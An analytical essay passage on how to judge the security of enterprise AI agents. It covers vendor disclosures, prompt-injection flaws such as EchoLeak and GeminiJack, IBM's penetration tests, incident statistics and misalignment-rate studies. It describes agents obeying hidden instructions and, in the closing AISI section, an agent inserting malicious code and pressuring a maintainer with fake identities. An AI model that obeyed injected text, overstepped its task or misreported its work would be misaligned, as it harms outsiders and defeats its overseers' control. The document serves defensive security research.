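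HubSpot says on its AI trust page that its AI features run on the same secure infrastructure as the rest of its platform. That is a good reason to expect similar protection for stored data, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to make sensible decisions about refunds, because the older parts of the platform didn't read messages from strangers and decide what to do next.

One outside test covers some of what the certificates don't. G2, a commercial site for software reviews, ran Breeze's Customer Agent through 50 customer-service tasks four times. It passed 18.5 tasks on average, or 37%. A language model graded its replies at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy. These figures come from G2's own set-up, and G2 gives no points for missing tasks, so they are not a failure rate for the retailer's shop. The tasks also don't measure resistance to attack. Still, the policy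 score is much more relevant to the retailer's £50 limit than anything in a SOC 2 report.

Some enterprise vendors differ from HubSpot. The *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026), from the login software company Okta, covers one specific agent, which was then in beta. Okta's cards are meant to cover intended uses, limitations and evaluation, though Okta adds that they are not technical reports. Salesforce's impact report on its AI and agents has a chapter on testing and evaluation that includes model benchmarks. ServiceNow's approach is probably more common. For the Claude model inside its Build Agent tool, ServiceNow refers customers to Anthropic's system card, which covers the model but not the tool.

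### Whose use the usage studies cover

AI companies also publish studies of how people use their products. These could show how a deployed system behaves with real users, but most cover consumers.

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), analysed messages from consumer accounts and excluded business and education plans. It found that most messages were unrelated to work, as one would expect from that sample, but this provides little evidence about use inside companies. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), used 200,000 conversations with the free Bing Copilot to study which occupations AI might affect, but excluded the Copilot that employers buy for their staff.

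Anthropic's early studies left out business customers who used the API, but its September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index* report compared a million API transcripts with a million conversations from the Claude app. Customers handed over a task instead of working through it with the model in 77% of the API transcripts and about half of the app conversations. This difference is direct evidence that consumer chats are a poor guide to business use. It also suggests that studies limited to consumers understate how much AI systems do without a person in the conversation.

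Even the API sample covers only Anthropic's own API, so it misses use of Claude through other providers. ServiceNow, for example, lists Amazon's cloud service as its source of Claude. Each API record also contains only what the customer's software sent and what the model returned. If the retailer's agent requested a £90 refund and an employee rejected it an hour later, Anthropic would see only the request.

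Contracts that forbid data retention keep more conversations out of model developers' studies. HubSpot's Customer Agent, one of its Breeze agents, runs under such terms, and Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze supports only OpenAI's models. A shopper's conversation with the agent is therefore absent from OpenAI's consumer study, and OpenAI could not add it later because it keeps no copy. HubSpot and the shop may still have records, but they have published no comparable study.

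The customers who insist on these terms are probably not a random sample. Suppose they account for 30% of business requests, and 60% of their requests involve confidential data, compared with 20% of everyone else's. The true share of confidential requests is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%, but researchers studying only the retained records would find 20%. An AI company could reduce this bias by automatically counting some features of requests before deleting the text, if its contracts allowed it.

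### Transparency scores for the companies behind the models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed especially little about their training data and how people use their models after release. Some of the fall comes from a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score.

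Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can mention things an outsider would miss, so a low score for one of the six may partly reflect its refusal to take part.

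These scores are for models that are now old: o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google. The scores also don't carry over to agents. IBM got by far the highest score, 95 out of 100, for its Granite 3.3 model, but its agent platform, watsonx, is one of the four products in the Agent Index with no documented way to stop a running agent. Salesforce, HubSpot and ServiceNow aren't among the 13 companies scored.

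No newer edition of the AI Agent Index seems to have replaced the first set of 30. Its website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026, and many of the products had presumably changed by then. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour non-public disclosure, which may inform a regulator but will not reach the retailer.

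### When secrecy is justified

Vendors have two good reasons to keep some things private. The first is that attackers can use details such as unfixed jailbreaks, a filter's thresholds, and perhaps an agent's hidden instructions. Staufer and colleagues worried that even a list of gaps in documentation could lead attackers to weak products, and included only incidents that were already public.

This justifies delaying disclosure and omitting working attacks, but not withholding whether a vendor tested its agent, who did the testing, which version they used and how many attempts succeeded. Publishing a success rate might draw some attackers to the weakest product, but they can identify it by trying attacks themselves, often for the price of a trial account. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results of this kind for agents with far more users than most enterprise platforms.

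HubSpot's handling of ordinary software flaws shows that disclosing a flaw after repairing it is practical. In January 2026, outside researchers reported a critical flaw in Jinjava, HubSpot's open-source template software. HubSpot patched its own systems by the next day, then described the flaw publicly and credited the researchers. In July it did much the same for a WordPress plugin. Other people install both programs themselves, so HubSpot had more reason to announce the repairs than a vendor that fixes an agent on its own servers.

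The second reason is customer confidentiality. Shoppers didn't agree to have their complaints and addresses published, and removing names often isn't enough, because an order for one unusual pair of boots may identify the buyer. This is a strong reason to keep transcripts private and limit how long they're kept. But a vendor could still test a standard service agent with invented orders, so confidentiality explains the lack of studies of real use much better than the lack of tests.

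A vendor can also share results privately, with customers under a confidentiality agreement or with auditors who have deeper access. That would meet most of the retailer's needs, although buyers couldn't easily compare vendors and researchers couldn't check the claims. The retailer should ask its vendor for the full penetration-test report and check whether the testers attacked an agent or only the web application around it, whether that agent had a tool that could move money, and whether the testers hid instructions in the text it read. If the vendor won't share these details even under a confidentiality agreement, fear of attackers is no longer a convincing explanation for the refusal.

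## Comparing closed systems with open ones

Vendors seldom publish the kind of penetration-test report that the retailer wants to see. IBM Research published an exception in May 2026, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, which describes two tests its team ran on proprietary agents in 2025. The testers found much the same weaknesses that other researchers had reported in open agents, even though companies usually review their code more strictly than open projects do and have more to lose.

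### IBM's two tests

The first system was an assistant for programmers who keep their code on GitHub. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, searches the code and proposes a fix. The testers had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack instead of the live service. They write that the inside information mostly saved them time and that they could have managed without it.

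Someone with permission only to file bug reports could steer the assistant. If a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. An attacker could also hide instructions in a report that the assistant would process but a developer looking at the page wouldn't see. The developers allowed the assistant only a short list of commands, but some had obscure features that let the testers run whatever they liked on the hosting servers. From there they could reach copies of other projects.

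The second system was a platform on which users build chatbot agents and give them tools. The testers acted as an ordinary user. The platform put few limits on the code an agent could run, because its developers saw it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before real use. In one test, the model identified code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The environment where the code ran had unrestricted internet access and contained sensitive internal files. It also kept data between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

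Afterwards, the testers asked the developers how they had protected their systems. The GitHub assistant's team relied partly on user approval, and argued that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The developers also trusted cloud infrastructure that had worked well for ordinary applications, but its monitoring missed the attacks because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The systems also did not always log the agent's intermediate steps, which would make a failure hard to reconstruct. An outsider could have found the flaw in the command list, but probably would not have learned that the monitoring had missed the attacks.

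The retailer's approval queue is better than a tag because staff see a large refund after the agent proposes it. But if the queue shows staff a cleaned-up version of the customer's message while the agent reads the raw text, a hidden instruction could get past them in the same way. The retailer can check this in its own system without anyone's permission.

### How much two tests can show

The paper doesn't name the two products or explain why it covers them. IBM's team regularly tests both internal and external systems, and a test that found nothing would presumably have made a less interesting paper. Even a random sample of two products would be weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are. If only 22% of proprietary agents had them, two chosen at random would both have them about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The tests are good evidence that strict code review doesn't reliably prevent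 these weaknesses, but they can't show whether closed agents are safer on average.

The comparison with open agents is also less rigorous than it sounds, because IBM's team relied on what others had published and did not attack an open agent with the same effort. The GitHub assistant ran on open models, and its file-browsing tools resembled those of an open project, so it's not very surprising that it shared some of the same problems.

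To assess whether agents have become more secure since 2025, the aim stated in the abstract, the team examined the code of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. By then OpenClaw had several layers of defence, including restricted environments for its tools, but its main session still ran outside such an environment by default. This is useful information about OpenClaw, but it isn't a retest of the two proprietary products, and outsiders can't tell from it whether their developers fixed them.

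Reports on larger platforms give IBM's findings some support. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one compromised agent on Google's agent platform could take over every other agent in the same project. Zenity Labs found a similar problem on Amazon's platform and blamed weak isolation and overly broad default permissions, according to a second-hand summary, *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (ClawBeat, 2026). Weak separation between an agent and its surroundings therefore seems to recur in closed systems, as it does in open ones.

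### Reported flaws in enterprise agents

Security companies have also reported flaws in enterprise products without an invitation from the vendor. The best documented is EchoLeak, which affected the Microsoft 365 Copilot that employers provide to staff. An outsider's email could cause Copilot to leak an organisation's confidential data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the flaw the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, using "real-world" to mean that the product was real. They write that private reporting and a timely fix prevented harm.

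GeminiJack was a similar weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise, with the instructions hidden in shared documents, emails or calendar entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security told Google about the flaw the day it was discovered. Google later fixed it but, according to SC Media, did not disclose the technical details of the fix. So other vendors can't easily learn from it.

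AppOmni, a security company, found a flaw in ServiceNow that had less to do with the model than with the system around it. New connections for AI agents accepted weak proof of identity, so an outsider could pose as another user. AppOmni considers that weakness fairly minor on its own, but it became serious because ServiceNow gave customers a ready-made agent that could create almost any kind of record, including a new administrator account. This fits IBM's view that many agent vulnerabilities are old weaknesses attached to more powerful software.

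Tests of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, come closer to the retailer's situation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how Zenity attacked a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built. Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent and got it to reveal other customers' details. Those customers were invented, according to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*.

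| Product | Finder | What the finder worked on | Told the vendor | Became public | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Security | A controlled demonstration that began with an outside email | January 2025 | June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | Noma Security | A demonstration in a Gemini Enterprise environment | June 2025 | December 2025 | No reported victim |
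| ServiceNow AI agents | AppOmni | An administrator's view of the product, with some of the vendor's code hidden | October 2025 | January 2026 | None known in January 2026 |
| Copilot Studio | Zenity | A replica of a company's agent | – | July 2025 | None: a test on a replica |
| Copilot Studio | Tenable | Its own agent, with invented customers | – | December 2025 | None: a test on invented data |

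These companies sell security products, so they have a reason to make their findings sound alarming. AppOmni calls its discovery the most severe AI-driven vulnerability to date, and the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros admits to being instinctively suspicious of such reports. But the vendors fixed the first three flaws, and Microsoft did not play down EchoLeak, which it gave a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US government's vulnerability database gave it only 7.5.

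"No known exploitation" is reassuring only if someone could have detected an attack. The same paper describes a related leak in ChatGPT's research agent, in which the data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the customer's own logs might have contained no trace of it. ServiceNow and the US cybersecurity agency CISA both recorded no exploitation of the AppOmni flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the flaw. Those records are better evidence than no report at all, but they describe the situation in January 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing prompt-injection tools for use against AI agents.

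Attackers did use another ServiceNow flaw. Searchlight Cyber reported it to the company on 1 April 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026). ServiceNow released patches on 13 July, and researchers confirmed the first attacks four days later, according to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*. The flaw let outsiders run code on the platform beneath the agents, so it reveals little about how the agents handle hostile messages. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* notes that ServiceNow had updated the copies it hosts, but customers who host their own had to install the patch themselves. This gives a retailer on a hosted platform an advantage over someone who runs OpenClaw at home and forgets to update it.

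The published case closest to the retailer's own is probably that of a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. Rein Security says it found a chain of flaws in the assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Shoppers can talk to an assistant like that, whereas an agent that handles a company's payroll has no public chat window. So even among enterprise agents, outside researchers are likely to find more flaws in the ones that face customers.

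Only the vendor can see how thousands of customers configure their agents. Microsoft (2026) lists ten mistakes it repeatedly sees in real Copilot Studio agents, such as sharing an agent too widely, leaving it open to people who haven't logged in, or giving it more privileges than it needs. Although the post also promotes Microsoft's security product, Defender, it is some of the best evidence that enterprise customers make mistakes much like those of OpenClaw users who leave their installations open to the internet.

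### How failures reach incident databases

A simple way to compare open and closed systems would be to count recorded incidents. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported concerns for three of the 13 enterprise platforms in their Index (23%), three of the 12 chat products (25%) and two of the five browser agents (40%). On these figures, enterprise platforms and chat products appear to have problems at about the same rate, and one more enterprise platform with a known incident would make the enterprise rate higher.

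The AI Agent Index's three enterprise entries also record different kinds of event. Microsoft's entry lists EchoLeak. ServiceNow's entry, *AI Agents*, cites earlier work by AppOmni, labelled "risk research, not an incident report". It omits the identity flaw, which ServiceNow fixed in October 2025 but did not describe in a public advisory until January 2026, after the Index's cut-off date.

Databases of AI incidents depend on someone reporting the incidents publicly. For the AI Incident Database, which Piao and colleagues used, that is usually the press or the public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups press articles about the same event and uses AI to classify them. Registers of software flaws depend on researchers and vendors. Microsoft, for example, issues the official records for flaws in its own products, including the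 MITRE entry *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

Collecting incidents from press reports can make a research demonstration look like a case of actual harm, so a count of those incidents is partly a count of successful research. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) lists eleven articles about GeminiJack. The monitor's notes class nine of them as reports of an incident, in which harm occurred, and two as reports of a hazard, in which harm was only plausible, and the entry as a whole counts as an incident. The monitor treated some flaws in the consumer version of Gemini the same way, although according to one of its notes in the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), nobody had reported any data theft.

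Ordinary failures inside companies are less likely to become public than those of consumer chatbots, whose users can post a screenshot of a bizarre answer within a minute. Suppose a retailer's AI agent refunds £45 for boots that a customer never sent back. The sum is below the limit for human review, so no employee sees it. An accountant may notice weeks later that refunds are up and blame a bad batch of boots. Even if somebody traces the loss to the agent, the retailer has little reason to tell anyone but the vendor, and its contract may forbid it to share the vendor's reply. If the agent leaks personal data, the law may require the retailer to tell a regulator, but the report needn't become public or mention AI.

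Failures of this kind often become public because the company involved chose to disclose them. In September 2025, Google found that its Gemini Enterprise API had sent a limited number of responses from other companies' models to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. No attacker was involved, and a customer who received another customer's response might well have mistaken it for a hallucination. Failures in internal deployments also become public this way. The 2026 failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own security tests are known from disclosures by the organisations involved, according to Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

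An empty record is therefore weak evidence of safety. If each serious failure has a chance *d* of reaching a database, and the failures are independent, the chance that *N* failures leave no entry at all is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If each serious failure has a 1% chance of being recorded (*d* = 1%), a platform could have 100 of them and still have a 37% chance of an empty record. That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 failures. With *d* = 10%, about 29 would be enough. Nobody seems to know the real value of *d* for enterprise agents, and it surely differs between a public shopping assistant and a payroll tool, so a few recorded incidents could reflect a few failures or several hundred.

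### Separating real differences from differences in scrutiny

The cleanest way to compare closed and open systems is to run the same attacks on both with the same effort. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, used this method to compare two open frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. They built the same imaginary university information system in each, ran it on five commercial models, and tried 13 attacks on every combination, for 130 tests in all. The agents refused 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. Refusal rates varied much less between models, from 38.5% for the worst to 46.2% for the best.

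The scaffold therefore made more difference than the model, although someone comparing the two frameworks' published flaws might have attributed the gap to publicity. The exact figures are uncertain. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the frameworks would run from about 5 to 38 percentage points. One of the 13 "attacks" was a baseline request for legitimate student data, so even a perfect agent might not refuse them all. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

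Earlier tests by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that most risks appeared in both frameworks. The two results are compatible, because two systems can share a weakness but resist attacks on it at very different rates. IBM's conclusion is about the kinds of weakness, so it could be right even if closed agents are much harder to break. Researchers could test whether they are by adding a commercial platform to Nguyen and Husain's design, with the same model, tools, invented records and number of attempts. If the platform doesn't offer the same model, they would have to test several models on both the platform and the frameworks to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

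If such a test isn't possible, two teams can search the same system independently and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish, and estimate the total as

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In an open agent, the teams might find 12 and 10 flaws, with 8 in common, which gives 14 different flaws and an estimated total of 15. In a closed agent, they might find only 4 and 3, with 1 in common, which gives 6 different flaws and an estimated total of 12. The open agent has more than twice as many known flaws, but most of that difference comes from how many the teams missed in the closed one. An overlap of one flaw gives only a very rough estimate, and if both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Still, when the two lists barely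 overlap, a small number of known flaws is not good evidence that the agent has few flaws.

A sudden rise in reported flaws can reflect more attention rather than worse software. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attacks to one shared flaw. This cluster of attacks doesn't mean that agents became four times less secure that month. Similarly, if reports about a platform jump when its vendor opens a bounty, but the software has barely changed, the jump mostly reflects how hard people are looking. A later fall is better evidence of improvement if people are still looking just as hard.

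If the retailer's vendor says "We know of no successful attacks," experienced testers may have spent a month looking for them, or nobody may have looked at all. The retailer should ask how many days the testers spent on the agent itself, whether they could see its code, and how long they took to find the first serious flaw. It could then compare the answers with a test of an open agent in which the testers had similar time and access.

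## Estimating how far a finding carries over

Suppose someone has compared the retailer's platform fairly with an open agent and measured a failure rate for each. The retailer still has to work out what those rates mean for agents nobody tested, including its own. Arithmetic alone puts only very wide limits on the answer. To narrow them, the retailer needs evidence about how much tested and untested systems differ.

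### Limits on the overall failure rate

AI systems in use come in several kinds, such as consumer apps, enterprise agents and internal tools. If kind *i* carries out a share $s_i$ of all tasks and fails at a fraction $r_i$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$R=\sum_i s_i r_i$$

The shares and the failure rates must use the same unit, so a failure rate per task goes with shares of tasks.

Researchers usually know the failure rate for only some kinds of system. Let *u* be the share of tasks done by systems they can't observe, and *r* the failure rate in the rest. In principle the unseen systems could never fail or always fail, so

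$$(1-u)r \le R \le (1-u)r+u$$

If the rate in observed systems (*r*) is 2% and the unobserved share (*u*) is 40%, the observed systems contribute 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% to the overall rate. The overall rate therefore lies between 1.2%, if the rate in unobserved systems is zero, and 41.2%, if it is 100%. Measuring *r* more precisely doesn't narrow this range, because its width always equals *u*.

A narrower range requires an assumption. If the unseen systems fail at a rate within a factor *k* of the observed one, their rate lies between *r*/*k* and *kr*, and

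$$r\left(1-u+\frac{u}{k}\right)\le R\le r\,(1-u+uk)$$

| Assumption about the unseen systems | Their failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.2% to 41.2% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.7% to 6% | 1.5% to 3.6% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.2% to 20% | 1.3% to 9.2% |

When observed failures are rare, the unseen systems can lower the overall failure rate by only 0.8 points, even if they never fail, but they could raise it by 39 points. Wrongly assuming that they resemble the observed systems could therefore underestimate the rate by much more than it could overestimate it, though this doesn't mean the unseen systems are likely to be worse.

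It can be easier to work backwards from a decision than to estimate the true failure rate. An insurer that covers many such businesses might accept an overall failure rate of up to 5%. The unseen systems would have to fail at 9.5% to reach that, nearly five times the observed rate. The insurer can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

The retailer has only one agent, so the overall rate matters less to it than the middle column of the table. Even that column may be too narrow, because individual agents vary around their group's average. If unseen agents fail 6% of the time on average, some may fail 1% of the time and others 20%. A factor that is reasonable for a whole population is therefore too small for a single system.

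### OpenAI's check on public conversations

The best evidence for choosing *k* would come from checking a prediction made from public data against private records. OpenAI published such a check in June 2026. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could use old public conversations to estimate how often new models misbehave in ChatGPT.

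The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random, removed the last reply from each, and had five newer OpenAI models write a replacement. They used one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, to check all the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and eight were forms of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

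Predictions from the old public chats were more accurate than one might expect. For 95% of them, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the prediction was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real figure would usually lie between about 1 and 110. That range is wide, but the behaviours' rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the predictions still separated common failures from rare ones.

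The average error was smaller, a factor of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories. It rose to 4.0 when the judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. A companion paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports an average of 2.44 for three of the models across all its categories using WildChat, and 1.75 using recent private conversations. At least for ordinary chat, outsiders could therefore learn, to within a small factor, nearly all of what OpenAI could learn about these rates from its own records.

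An average is a poor guide to how wrong a single prediction can be, so 11 is a safer value for *k* than 3.6. In the worked example, a factor of 3.6 gives an overall rate of 1.4% to 4.1%, and a factor of 11 gives 1.3% to 10%.

The method was less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of the misalignment categories as closest to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors in those six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories, which is hard to reconcile with the average error, a factor of 3.6. An error expressed as a factor can't be less than 1, so the six categories would average at least 37 and all eight at least 15, even with a geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight. The two figures presumably measure error in different ways, so it would be unwise to put 37 into the formula. Doing so would give an upper limit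 of about 31%, which is not much better than assuming nothing. Still, the method clearly did worse in the categories closest to agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they could show little about how a model behaves in the middle of a long task with tools.

### What the check leaves out

Sheahan and Carroll's comparison used the same model and the same surrounding OpenAI safety software on both sides, so only the conversations differed. The error therefore measures only the effect of differences between what people asked for in 2023 and what they ask for now. The retailer and its vendor have also changed the scaffold, the permissions and the people who check the output, and the comparison doesn't cover the effect of those changes.

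GPT-5 Thinking also graded both sets of replies. If it tends to miss a certain kind of lie, it would do so in both the public and private chats, and the two rates would still agree. The study is good evidence that one measured rate predicts the other, but weaker evidence that either rate is correct.

All the private records came from one developer's product. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own staff, chats with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A shopper's complaint to a retailer's agent would reach a model through an API, so their data would not include it. WildChat also consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies'.

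Rankings of models may carry over better than rates of misaligned behavior. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from an Anthropic auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios instead of real chats, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll point out that the methods may agree because both mostly pick up common faults, so the agreement might not extend to rare and serious ones. For closely related models in the GPT-5 series, comparing answers to WildChat prompts identified the better model only 64% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A retailer could reasonably use such a ranking to choose between two very different models, but not to decide whether last month's update made its agent safer.

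### The same model in different surroundings

Before a new model's release, Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how it would behave in use. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model reply, and graded the reply. They call this deployment simulation, and they used it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. After release, they compared the forecasts with the new model's actual behavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use.

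In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a forecast that took much less work, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, partly because many rates had barely changed. If someone has measured a running agent's recent failure rate, that rate may be hard to improve on as a forecast.

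Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so that both the model and the users matched. Most of the largest errors remained, because the test software differed from the live product. Without those differences, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

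OpenAI had its own model, its own code and real conversations, but its estimate was still wrong by a factor of 21 because the test surroundings differed slightly from those in deployment. The hypothetical researcher who built refund agents in a trial account had much less to work with. If only the users differ between a study and a deployed system, there is some support for an error factor between 3 and 11. If the scaffold and tools differ too, a factor of 10 is a reasonable starting point, but the error could be larger.

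A more realistic test environment can reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues also replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. They couldn't let an unreleased model change live systems, so a second model simulated its tools' replies. A judge asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. Few outsiders would have those materials for someone else's agent. The team had also tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so the figure may overstate how realistic it is.

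No replay of ordinary traffic will reliably find very rare failures. If a test of *n* independent cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.003%. If a retailer tries 300 messages on its agent and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or 50 failures a month if the retailer receives 5,000 messages a month.

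### Which way the bias runs

If the unseen systems fail at a rate $r_u$, the observed rate is wrong by

$$R-r=u\,(r_u-r)$$

The observed failure rate could be too low or too high, because there are good reasons to expect unseen systems to fail either more or less often than the ones studied.

Enterprise agents often handle confidential data, and the platforms in the AI Agent Index can start work when an email arrives, with nobody watching. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the agent could work while its user did something else, and some agents processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A hidden instruction that reaches such an agent overnight may have hours to take effect. Some deployed agents also run on older models than the ones researchers test. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they keep the old model because a new one can break an agent whose instructions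 they had tuned to the old one.

However, companies often give agents narrow permissions, control who can use them and monitor what they do. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and supervision is easier. Even the agents that served customers mostly assisted an expert who checked the final output. These controls can fail, and one company's monitoring missed attacks by IBM's testers, but an agent with a weak control is usually still safer than a test agent with none.

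These reasons don't simply cancel out, because they affect different things. Confidential data increases the harm when a model follows a hidden instruction, but doesn't make the model more likely to follow it. Read-only access limits what an attacker gains without making the model more resistant. A human check can stop an attack even after the model has followed the instruction.

Suppose a model obeys hidden instructions in 10% of attempts, both in the laboratory and in use. Staff monitor 70% of the unseen agents and catch four out of five bad actions, so 2% of attempts on those agents succeed. The other 30% run unattended, and 10% of attempts on them succeed. The average is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, so the laboratory figure of 10% would be more than double the average risk. It would still be right for the unattended agents, where an attack may also do the most damage before anyone notices.

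On the available evidence, published success rates from unsupervised test agents are probably too high for the average enterprise agent. For agents that run unattended on sensitive data, they may understate the damage. This judgement relies heavily on Pan and colleagues, whose interviewees may well be more careful than most.

### AISI's test with the safeguards off

A test's settings can matter as much as the choice of system. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents can hack into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it.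 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Models went beyond their task in ten of the 122 runs (8%), but that figure depends on the mix of models, as in the sum at the start of this section. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Without Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been about 1%.

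AISI wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that block help with hacking. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. One agent left public messages that helped later agents reuse its accounts, so the 43 runs weren't independent and provide less information than 43 independent runs would.

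Even so, 21% is not a sensible estimate for an ordinary business agent. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic had found four earlier incidents involving its own models, all in cybersecurity tests that one partner had built and accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million further transcripts flagged by an automated scan, and found nothing else as severe.

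But test settings that are unusual for a public product may be normal for a private one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters in its public counterpart, Fable 5. In that respect, the restricted deployment is closer to AISI's test than to anything the public can try. A researcher who tested only Fable 5 would get a rate that reflects the filters and could be too low for Mythos 5's invited users.

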